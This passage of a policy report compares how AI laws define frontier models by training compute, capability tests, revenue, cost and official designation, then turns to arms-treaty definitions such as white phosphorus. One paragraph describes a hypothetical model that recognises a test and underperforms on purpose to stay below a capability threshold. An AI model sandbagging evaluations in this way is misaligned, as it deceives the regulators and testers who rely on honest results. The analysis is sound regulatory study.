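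Counting only the operations that directly adjust the model's parameters gives 7.2 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. Counting under the Commission's rules gives 1.27 × 10^25, and counting everything gives 1.62 × 10^25, both above the threshold. If every figure were ten times larger, the counting method would decide whether the model exceeded California's threshold.

The guidelines use the narrow count for the 10^23 threshold. For the 10^25 threshold, providers should include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, because the Act refers to the "cumulative" amount. The Commission considers a complete list impossible because techniques change so fast, but it gives examples.

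**Reinforcement learning.** Training after pre-training used to add very little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, one such stage, added about 1% to the pre-training compute of Llama's 405-billion-parameter model. For DeepSeek's R1, a later reasoning model, training after pre-training took about 20% of the total. In an extreme case, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each practice move and 10^11 to learn from it, so a count that included only the learning would be too low by a factor of more than 500.

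SB 53 explicitly includes compute used for reinforcement learning but doesn't specify which parts of the process count. The European guidelines have no separate rule for reinforcement learning, but they include compute used to generate text for training, which covers the attempts a model produces during reinforcement learning. They exclude the compute used to train the model that grades those attempts and don't specify whether the compute used to run it counts. Erben and colleagues would include the compute used to run it.

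Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to generate synthetic text for training counts toward a model's total unless the text is publicly accessible. The Commission made this exception because it may be impossible to tell such text from other public data, but the exception lets a developer lower its total by publishing the text. A developer that buys private synthetic data may not know how many operations were used to generate it. Erben and colleagues would have excluded synthetic data because developers can reuse it for other models and auditors would struggle to identify it, though they concede that the Act's preamble lists generating it among the activities to count.

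If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the guidelines count the compute used to generate all 100. They don't count the compute used in a failed data-generation experiment if the developer discards the results. There is a rationale for this, since a model learns nothing from a batch that is discarded entirely. But keeping even one sample means counting the whole batch, so somebody has to decide where one batch ends and the next begins.

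In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose a student with 8 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B supplies a prediction for each token. Training the student takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, but running the teacher takes 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds the European threshold by itself.

The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher but include the compute used to run it when it writes private text for the student. They don't specifically address this case, in which the student learns directly from the teacher's predictions. Their general rule suggests that the compute used to produce those predictions counts, and Erben and colleagues would count it. If so, the provider of a fairly small model would have to notify the Commission, though it could still argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

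California's SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe New York's law as covering models distilled from very large ones, but they cite an earlier version of the bill. Gluck compares SB 53 with the amended New York text, which has the same definition.

In Europe, the compute used for an experiment doesn't count if the experiment helped the model only through what people learned from it. SB 53 refers to "the original training run", in the singular, which suggests the same result. A run that fails partway and restarts from a saved copy is harder to classify. The compute used between the saved copy and the failure didn't affect the finished model, so it probably doesn't count under either law. A developer using the hardware formula would have to subtract it, because the chips were still running during that time.

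**Merged models.** Developers sometimes create a model by averaging the parameters of two others or assembling existing parts. The guidelines count the training compute of every component, so merging two models trained separately with 6 × 10^24 operations each gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25. They don't specify how to count two models built from the same base model. Erben and colleagues would count the base once, which seems the only sensible reading of "cumulative".

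The study and the guidelines differ more seriously over a mixture-of-experts model built from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 operations. The guidelines seem to require the sum, 10^26. The study would use the largest figure, 10^25, because combining the models adds much less capability than the sum implies, though it acknowledges that developers could exploit this to hide operations. SB 53 includes "material modifications" to an earlier model but doesn't specify whether a merger is one.

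Chips run about twice as fast when they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. This is defensible because Erben and colleagues report that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in 32-bit and 16-bit formats. But a developer using the hardware formula has to enter the chip's peak speed for the format used in training, or the estimate will be off by about a factor of two.

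The study also considers BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with additions of very small numbers. It suggests reducing the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16, which would cut the total for a model of Llama's size and data from 3.8 × 10^25 to about 10^24. That reduction seems far too large, because the 0.16 comes from a comparison of energy use, and an addition is still an operation even if it takes little electricity. SB 53 has a small advantage because it counts "integer or floating-point operations". The AI Act counts only floating-point operations, so a developer that trained a model largely with integers could argue that most of the operations don't count.

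### When someone changes the model later

The European guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model, even after release. A model released at 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore cross the threshold two years later through updates. This mostly settles whether "model" means one set of weights or a series of versions. A provider could still object that the Act's preamble describes the compute total as including work "prior to deployment".

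Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the operations used to train the original. A third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B and about 1.1 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3. A company that can't find or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model that is 3.3 × 10^24, so a company that couldn't find or estimate Llama's total would face a limit about three quarters lower than one that knew it.

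The rule is relative because adding the same amount of data takes more operations in a larger model. It works less well for a series of small changes. If four companies each added 30% of the original total in turn, they would more than double the computation, but none would meet the criterion. The Commission could still treat one of them as the provider, since the underlying question is whether a modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present.

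California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, according to a California State Assembly analysis. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that SB 53 dropped this threshold and counts the compute used for later changes toward a single total. If one company trains a model with 9.8 × 10^25 operations and releases it for anyone to download, and a second company fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^24, the total is 1.01 × 10^26, so the modified model seems to be a frontier model.

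It is less clear who has to publish the report on the model. A "frontier developer" is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the definition. The first company stopped short of the threshold. The second did only 3% of the computation and might argue that it never used close to 10^26 operations. If a court agreed, there would be a frontier model with no frontier developer. If the court instead attributed the total to the second company, a small firm could acquire legal duties by making a modest change to another company's model.

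Adding one sentence to the statute would fix this. In California, only the legislature can add it, on the Department of Technology's advice. According to Gluck, New York gave its regulators power to make rules under the RAISE Act, so they may be able to clarify the same wording sooner.

### How many models exceed each threshold

Public counts rely mainly on Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from what developers publish about their models and hardware. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, an article on the July 2025 guidelines, cites at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might be.

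The figures for 10^25 are less reliable. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, reported that Epoch AI's database had 12 notable models above that threshold in April 2026. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave a number above 30. It is unlikely that 18 models crossed the threshold in a few weeks, so the smaller number may cover only models that meet Epoch AI's test of being notable. The May item also gives the growth in training compute as 44-fold a year, while Erben and colleagues give a four- to fivefold increase, so 44 may be a misprint for 4.4. The safer conclusion is only that at least a dozen models had passed the threshold by spring 2026 and that more would follow. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months.

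A count for 10^26 would involve more guesswork, because most leading companies keep their parameter and token numbers secret. But existing hardware can reach the threshold. By July 2024, xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, which at 40% utilisation could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

### Why the thresholds differ by a factor of ten

Neither the EU nor the American lawmakers explained their numbers, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. The best clue is the training compute of the leading models in 2023, when officials chose both numbers. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, each with a peak of roughly 300 trillion operations per second. Training runs usually last two to four months, so at 20% to 60% utilisation, GPT-4 would have taken between 0.8 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 operations.

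The European threshold therefore sat close to the best model of the day, which fits Erben and colleagues' view that the EU probably wanted to cover models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. The American threshold was at least twice any plausible figure for GPT-4, so it was likely to affect only models nobody had built yet. California then used 10^26 in SB 1047 and SB 53, and the other states followed.

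The difference also suits the laws' stated aims. SB 53's legislative findings refer to the "very most advanced" systems and to sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. The EU's idea of systemic risk is broader and includes harm to fundamental rights. But neither aim implies a specific compute threshold.

The largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold in 17 to 20 months, so the leading developers were bound to exceed both thresholds soon. The difference between the thresholds matters most to the companies just behind the leaders. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany pressed the Commission in 2025 to raise its threshold of 10^25 and ease the burden on their own firms. They could want a higher threshold even if they found the existing one clear.

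The Commission can raise the threshold without new legislation. It planned to review the threshold in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed to a change. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), but the threshold still appeared to be 10^25 in December. California's first official review of its own definition is due by 1 January 2027.

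Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 training operations. They argue that the current threshold covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators can properly examine only a limited number. They would use the threshold to pick out roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also acknowledge that better training methods keep reducing the operations needed for any given level of capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The right direction depends on whether the law is meant to track the most advanced models or to cover every model with certain capabilities.

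One suggestion is a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and a model trained with 6 × 10^25 would be covered. If a rival then trained a model with 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and the first developer would be released from its duties, although its model hadn't changed. That makes sense if regulators want to concentrate on the leaders, but it would be hard to explain to anyone worried about what the first model can do.

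## Capability, revenue and official designation

A developer and a regulator can agree on how many operations it took to train a model but disagree about how well that number indicates danger. Laws on frontier models aim to prevent disasters such as engineered pandemics. Using training compute as the legal test helps only if the models that could cause such disasters are mostly the ones that took the most compute to train. Lawmakers have also considered tests based on a model's capabilities, its cost, the size of its developer or an official's judgment that it needs monitoring. All of these tests cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

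### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute. They argue that models trained with more operations generally predict text better, that models that predict text better tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more damage when people misuse them or rely on them too heavily. They accept that each of these relationships is loose, and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

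Their reasons for using compute anyway are mostly practical. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Compute is also hard to cheat on, because with a given training method, using less of it produces a worse model, whereas a developer might be able to lower one particular test score with little other loss. Compute also tracks spending. Heim and Koessler estimate, on optimistic assumptions, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, which keeps most universities and start-ups below that threshold.

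Their argument depends on a crude test triggering only cheap duties at first, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. The results should then determine whether the developer has to do anything more expensive. Whether a cut-off is too low therefore depends on the duties it triggers. In the earlier example of 100 AI systems, the low cut-off wrongly covered 21 harmless ones. Testing those systems at $100,000 each would cost $2.1 million in total, while delaying them by a year, at $50 million each, would cost more than $1 billion.

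SB 53 suits this approach because its main duties are to publish and report. The EU's AI Act suits it less well because it also requires providers to reduce systemic risks, though Heim and Koessler think codes of practice can tie risk-reduction measures to test results.

Compute has also been a fairly good indicator of which models are leading. According to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) catalogue ways around the thresholds in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, but even they conclude that lawmakers rely on them because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

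### What a fixed number misses

The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of Cohere, a model developer. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Much of her evidence is of small models outperforming large ones. For example, Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has about 22 times as many parameters.

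However, parameter counts exaggerate the difference in training compute. Falcon's developer trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, so the standard formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. Falcon is still the worse model despite its larger training run, but it used only about five times as much compute as Llama, although it has 22 times as many parameters. Llama also came out seven months later, so the comparison is partly between old and new methods.

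That matters because "compute tracks capability" can mean two things. One is that among models released at about the same time, those trained with the most compute are usually the most capable. Hooker's examples weaken that claim but don't refute it, since nobody disputes that badly trained large models exist. The other is that 10^26 operations will produce roughly the same capability next year as this year, which is clearly false.

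The rate at which the compute needed for a given performance falls is hard to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about tenfold a year, but its individual results range from twofold to 400-fold, and it describes the method as quite unreliable. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates between threefold and 60-fold.

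These rates have very different consequences for a threshold of 10^26 operations. The table shows how many operations would produce the same capability later.

| Yearly reduction | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Tenfold | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

At the slowest rate, California's threshold would have to fall almost to Europe's within two years to keep covering the same capability. At the fastest, it would have to fall below the 10^23 operations that the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

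Small developers may not benefit at these average rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important improvements save more compute in larger training runs, so they have helped companies with big budgets more than those with small ones. If that is right, a small laboratory will take longer than the table implies to match last year's best model, and compute will remain a better guide to who is ahead than Hooker suggests.

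Developers can also get around the compute threshold without general progress in efficiency. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises the four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identify: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model runs. The European counting rules deal with some merged and distilled models but do much less about compute used when the model runs.

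A model can use more compute to answer a question by reasoning at greater length or by making many attempts and choosing the best. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more compute in training can reduce the compute needed for each answer about tenfold. If the reverse works equally well, a developer could train with a tenth of the compute and make up for it by using three to ten times more on each answer. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^26, and SB 53 would not cover it. *Beyond Training* found that none of the laws and codes it compared imposes a duty based on the compute used to answer questions. Such a duty would be awkward to write because customers decide how long to run a model after its release.

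A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can therefore become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

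Hooker proposes replacing the fixed number with a percentile of the models released each year, and compute alone with an index of several measures. The percentile cutoff depends on which models are counted. If the law covered the top 5% of 200 models, it would cover 10. If hobbyists then published another 200 small models, it would cover 20, even though the top 10 were the same. An index avoids relying on a single measure, but someone has to decide how much each measure counts.

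### Testing what a model can do

A law could instead test capability directly. The EU's AI Act does this in principle, since it defines systemic-risk models by "high impact capabilities" and uses training compute only as grounds for presuming that a model has them. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that a small student model nearly as capable as its teacher might therefore count even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations.

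Most proposed capability tests compare a model with its rivals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would cover general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar definition, which covers models that outperform all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months.

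These definitions keep up with progress automatically, but the number of models they cover depends on how fast progress is. If the best score rose from 50 to 90 in a year, every model scoring above 50 would be less than a year behind, and there might be forty of them. If it rose only from 88 to 90, perhaps three models would qualify. As *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges, a slowdown would leave very few systems covered, even if the models just below the threshold were as dangerous as before.

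Benchmarks are also proxies, since a model's average score in mathematics, coding and general knowledge may not show whether it can help someone make a virus more contagious. President Biden's 2023 executive order came closer to the real concern by describing models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. But as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observes, nobody can judge whether a model fits that description as objectively as they can count the operations used to train it.

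Results also depend heavily on how the tester uses the model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding a software flaw on each attempt, and a program can check whether it has succeeded. With 20 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once rises to 88%. If the legal threshold is 50%, the number of attempts the tester allows can determine whether the law covers the model. Access to a search engine or a code interpreter can make a similar difference. Heim and Koessler report that improvements made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

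Chance also affects test scores. A model that can do 55% of all tasks of some kind will score below 50% on a random sample of 100 tasks about 13% of the time. A sample of 400 reduces that to about 2%, but tests of dangerous capabilities often need experts and laboratories, so that many tasks may be too expensive.

A statutory definition that specified the tasks, tools, number of attempts and budget would be fairly precise, but it would need frequent revision, and developers could train their models for those tasks. If the statute leaves these details open, the company that runs the test chooses them. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) complains that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions.

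A model that can tell it is being tested may also score low on purpose. Suppose a model can do 80% of the tasks but recognises half of them as a test and fails those. It scores 40%, so a law with a 50% threshold doesn't cover it, although regulators would presumably want to examine a model that hides its abilities. Testers can disguise the tasks or fine-tune the model to do its best, but they need a lot of access to do this well. A compute threshold avoids this problem because the model's behaviour can't change how many operations its training took.

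A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a high score is that it has one. A model can underperform because of poor prompting, bad luck or deception, but unless it has memorised the answers, it can hardly score well on a difficult task that it can't do. This is a reason to use capability tests mainly to add models that fall below a compute threshold, and to be more careful about using them to exempt models above it. The clause that California's legislators removed from SB 1047 in 2024 would have added models, while the EU's procedure allows both additions and exemptions.

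### Regulating the company

The heavier duties in SB 53 depend on the developer's revenue as well as the model's compute. The bill originally had no revenue test. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the committee added a $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The enacted law raised the threshold to $500 million.

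A law could go further and regulate large AI companies without singling out models. Many of the risks depend on how a company behaves, including how well it protects its models from theft, what it lets them do internally and whether its staff can report problems. These practices affect all its models, so it makes little sense for a company's security duties to start and stop as individual models cross a threshold. Revenue is also easier to verify than compute, because accountants already audit it. Splitting a training run in two doesn't lower a company's revenue, and because SB 53 includes affiliates' revenue, a company would gain little by dividing itself into smaller ones.

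Revenue measures what a company sells, and a dangerous model may earn nothing. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product has no revenue. SB 53 also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so if a developer earned $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027, the heavier duties would begin only in January 2028. A test based on spending on AI research would cover such companies sooner, but it would require rules about which salaries and chips count as research spending.

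Estimates of how many companies exceed California's threshold differ. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates five to eight, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. CSIS names only xAI and OpenAI, but it relied on public compute estimates, which can't show that a company has crossed 10^26 operations if the company keeps its figures secret. The Brookings list is reasonable as a list of large AI companies, but some of them might not meet the compute condition. The statute gives a definite answer for each company, but only the companies have the compute figures needed to determine it.

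### Training cost

For a model to be covered, SB 1047 and the original version of New York's RAISE Act required it to have taken more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The cost threshold was meant to exempt developers who could reach 10^26 operations cheaply in the future.

Cost is a less stable measure than compute because it depends on prices. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours on H100s. That costs $126 million at $1.80 per chip-hour and $98 million at $1.40, so a discount could take the same model below a $100 million threshold. SB 1047 tried to prevent this by using average market prices at the start of training, but it relied on the developer's reasonable assessment of those prices. Market prices also fall over time. Heim and Koessler report that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles about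 every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run that costs $126 million today would cost less than $100 million in about eight months.

It is also unclear which costs should count. DeepSeek's R1 model reportedly cost about $6 million, but CSIS notes that the total compute costs that led to it seem to have been much higher. A pending Michigan bill would deal with this by covering a model that cost more than $5 million if its developer has spent over $100 million on models in the previous 12 months.

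The original RAISE Act included a separate clause to cover models like R1, which applied to any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. But the Act's duties applied only to a "large developer", which Gluck describes as one that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A newcomer that spent $8 million distilling someone else's frontier model would therefore have had no duties under the Act, even though its own model counted as a frontier model.

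According to Maldonado, amendments in March 2026 replaced the distillation clause and the $100 million floor with California's wording. CSIS suggests that legislators dropped distillation because naming one technique would miss small, powerful models made in other ways. New York seems to have dropped the floor to match California. The new definition is simpler but no longer tries to cover distilled models, which is an odd response to the worry that the old one missed too many small, powerful models.

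### Designation and rebuttal

The EU lets officials correct these errors. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a model that deserves designation even though it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. The Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Another criterion is the model's impact on the market, which the Act presumes is high if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model. The Act doesn't specify how much weight each criterion has, so the test is much closer to a standard than a rule.

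Designation can cover an efficient model that no one foresaw, but developers can't predict it as easily as their own compute. It also takes staff time, and the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 is right and the unit doesn't grow, there will be more than four of these models for each member of staff, in addition to the work of finding dangerous models below the threshold.

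Conversely, a provider can use rebuttal to exempt a model above the threshold. According to Maldonado, the provider must show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Heim and Koessler think this makes sense because compute is such a crude measure. They also argue that "most advanced" refers to whichever models lead at the time, not to those that led when the Act passed. If so, rebuttal should become easier as a model ages, and could exempt some older models that a fixed threshold would still cover.

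The evidence is hard to trust because the provider usually knows far more about the model than the Commission does and has a strong incentive to present its weakest results. A provider that tested its model with one attempt per task could honestly report a poor score. The Commission can run its own evaluations, but staffing is again a problem.

Outsiders can at least check the outcome, because the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reassess its model's designation after six months.

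California considered a weaker kind of designation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" every year, but not to include less well-resourced developers or those well behind the frontier. If such developers turned out to create substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to report this to the legislature and wait for a new law. Though slow, this process would have answered an objection Governor Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones, and that concentrating on size could give the public "a false sense of security". The legislature dropped the power from SB 53, and the law Newsom signed still relies on size.

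### Four cases

The tests are easiest to compare on models that at least one of them gets wrong.

- **The small firm's model.** A start-up with $30 million in revenue uses investors' money to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $250 million. It matches the best models available.
- **The distilled model.** A company with $2 billion in revenue, which has never trained a frontier model, distils one from a competitor's. Its training counts as 6 × 10^24 operations and costs $8 million. It is about six months behind the leaders.
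- **The narrow model.** A drug company with $5 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $380 million, entirely on genetic and protein sequences. It can design proteins but can't hold a conversation.
- **The in-house model.** A leading developer with $10 billion in revenue trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $630 million, and lets only its own staff use it, mainly for research.

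| Test | Small firm's | Distilled | Narrow | In-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: frontier model | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| SB 53: heavier duties | No | No | No | Yes |
| SB 1047, final version | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Original RAISE Act | Yes | Yes, but no duties | Yes | Yes |
| AI developer with over $500 million in revenue | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Within a year of the best on general benchmarks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if anyone can test it |
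| EU presumption | Yes, but rebuttable | No | No | Unclear |
| EU designation | Not needed | Possible | No | Unclear |

The small firm has to publish a report under SB 53 but doesn't need a framework for managing catastrophic risk, even though its model is as capable as those of companies that do. This exemption is a deliberate choice to protect start-ups. It is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a model is probably easier to steal from a firm with 40 employees than from Google.

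SB 53 and the EU's rules don't cover the narrow model because they apply only to general models. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have covered it, because they referred to an "artificial intelligence model". Whether they should have covered it depends on what the model can design. Heim and Koessler are unsure about a separate threshold for biological models, like the one in Biden's executive order. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to be useful would cover many laboratories. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead suggests adding separate capability thresholds for particular kinds of risk.

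Another weakness is that SB 53 covers an in-house model from the start of training but requires the developer to publish a report only when it releases the model. Every three months until then, a large developer has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Gluck. The original RAISE Act went further by defining "deploy" to include any use of a model other than to train, develop or evaluate it.

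European law is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out unreleased models that are "used for research, development or prototyping". This exclusion plainly covers an unfinished model that researchers are studying, but less obviously covers a finished model that does research for its developer every day. The phrase "used for research" fits both, though the drafters were probably thinking only of the first. This is an example of open texture, because the question hardly arose until models could do useful research.

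Only the original RAISE Act's definition covers all four models, but the Act imposes no duties on the company with the distilled one. A law could instead cover any model that meets at least one of several tests. That would include all four, along with many harmless models, so it would suit light duties better than heavy ones.

### Who can change the line

If every test goes out of date, it matters who can revise it and how quickly. Legislatures have the most authority but are usually the slowest. The EU's recent amendments to the AI Act were fast for legislation. The Commission proposed them on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, and they were in force by 29 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Legislators had reason to hurry, because duties they wanted to postpone were due to begin on 2 August, but the process still took eight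 months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, it falls by nearly 80% in that time.

The Commission can change the compute threshold faster through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under a power in the original law. Article 51 allows it to amend the threshold and add benchmarks in response to better algorithms or hardware. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission's reluctance to commit to a new number therefore stems more from disagreement over whether to raise or lower the threshold than from the speed of the procedure.

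California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost floor. Annual recommendations give legislators a regular occasion to act, but developers can lobby them to ignore the recommendations.

A US federal agency can revise a definition without a new statute if Congress has given it the power. It normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* estimates that this takes several months to several years, and a White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several more months. Agencies can skip some steps for good cause. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait before new restrictions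 on selling AI chips to China took effect.

Agencies also have less freedom to interpret unclear statutes than they used to. Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous term, which is how the Department of Energy won the case about "small" electric motors. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. If the manufacturers brought the same case today, the department would be more likely to lose.

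*Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies, so it doesn't govern how California's courts interpret SB 53. It would matter if Congress passed a law like the House draft that Maldonado describes, which uses California's definition. Congress can avoid most of the problem by expressly telling an agency to define "frontier model" and keep the definition current. Maldonado wants Congress to give that task to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and to require a definition based on capabilities.

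If Congress's instruction allowed an agency to change only the number of operations, the agency couldn't switch to another measure when compute stopped being useful. An agency that could choose any measure of "frontier" would be best able to keep up with the technology, but also most likely to lose in court. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, courts look for clear authorisation before they let an agency decide matters of great economic importance. Some commentators also expect the Court to revive an old rule against delegating legislative power, which it has used to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935.

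## Definitions in earlier treaties and regulations

An agency with the power to redefine "frontier model" will have to choose what kind of test to use, and so will the diplomats who return to Geneva in 2027. Lawmakers have already used most kinds of test to define other things. Arms treaties define weapons by their design, technical features or owners' intentions, and financial and labour laws use numerical thresholds. Many of these definitions are decades old, so readers can check whether people kept arguing after they had a precise text.

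### Smoke shells that burn

Protocol III to the CCW, adopted in 1980, restricts incendiary weapons such as napalm. It bans dropping them from aircraft on concentrations of civilians, but its rules for those fired from the ground are weaker. The protocol covers weapons "primarily designed to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury" (quoted in Ibbotson and Shang, 2025). It excludes munitions whose incendiary effects are incidental, and gives smoke and illuminating rounds as examples.

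White phosphorus catches fire when it is exposed to oxygen, burns at around 815°C and gives off dense white smoke for about seven minutes. Armies commonly use it to hide troops or light up a battlefield. Human Rights Watch's *Uncontrolled Burn* (2026) describes burns that sometimes reach the bone, and particles that can reignite when a doctor takes off the bandages. The protocol covers napalm bombs but not phosphorus shells, although the two can cause much the same injuries.

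Campaigners call this a loophole, but Human Rights Watch accepts that the shells' makers generally design them for smoke or light. The United States maintains that white phosphorus is mainly for illumination, according to Norwegian People's Aid (2024). Both sides can therefore apply the wording and reach the same classification, and they disagree about what the protocol should cover. Forces have also used white phosphorus to drive people out of fortifications and into gunfire. A shell made equally for that and for smokescreens would be harder to classify, because it would have no obvious primary purpose. Since the test is based on design rather than use, a commander who fires an ordinary smoke shell at a house to burn it still hasn't used an incendiary weapon under the protocol.

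States knowingly left phosphorus out of Protocol III. At a 1974 conference in Lucerne, burn specialists testified that napalm and phosphorus burns were generally deeper and more painful than others, and some states objected to leaving phosphorus out. After adopting the protocol, the CCW's members didn't take up the subject for 30 years, until Israel's heavy use of white phosphorus in Gaza brought it back in 2010. They gave Protocol III its own agenda item in 2017 and 2018, but Russia then blocked the item's renewal. At least 27 states asked for dedicated discussions between 2021 and 2025, but the consensus rule prevented them. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia also used this rule in November 2026 to keep the word "negotiate" out of the decision on autonomous weapons.

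Meanwhile, the use of white phosphorus continued. The researcher Ahmad Baydoun has documented 286 bursts over southern Lebanon between October 2023 and May 2026, though Human Rights Watch hasn't verified those from 2023 and 2024. Israel says it fires the shells to create smokescreens, according to SpaceWar. A broader definition wouldn't bind Israel, which isn't a party to Protocol III. Human Rights Watch also considers it unlawful under general IHL to burst these shells over populated areas, regardless of how the protocol classifies them. The definition therefore matters less than the long dispute over it suggests, although campaigners hope a stricter one would increase the stigma attached to these weapons.

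### Mines that a person can set off

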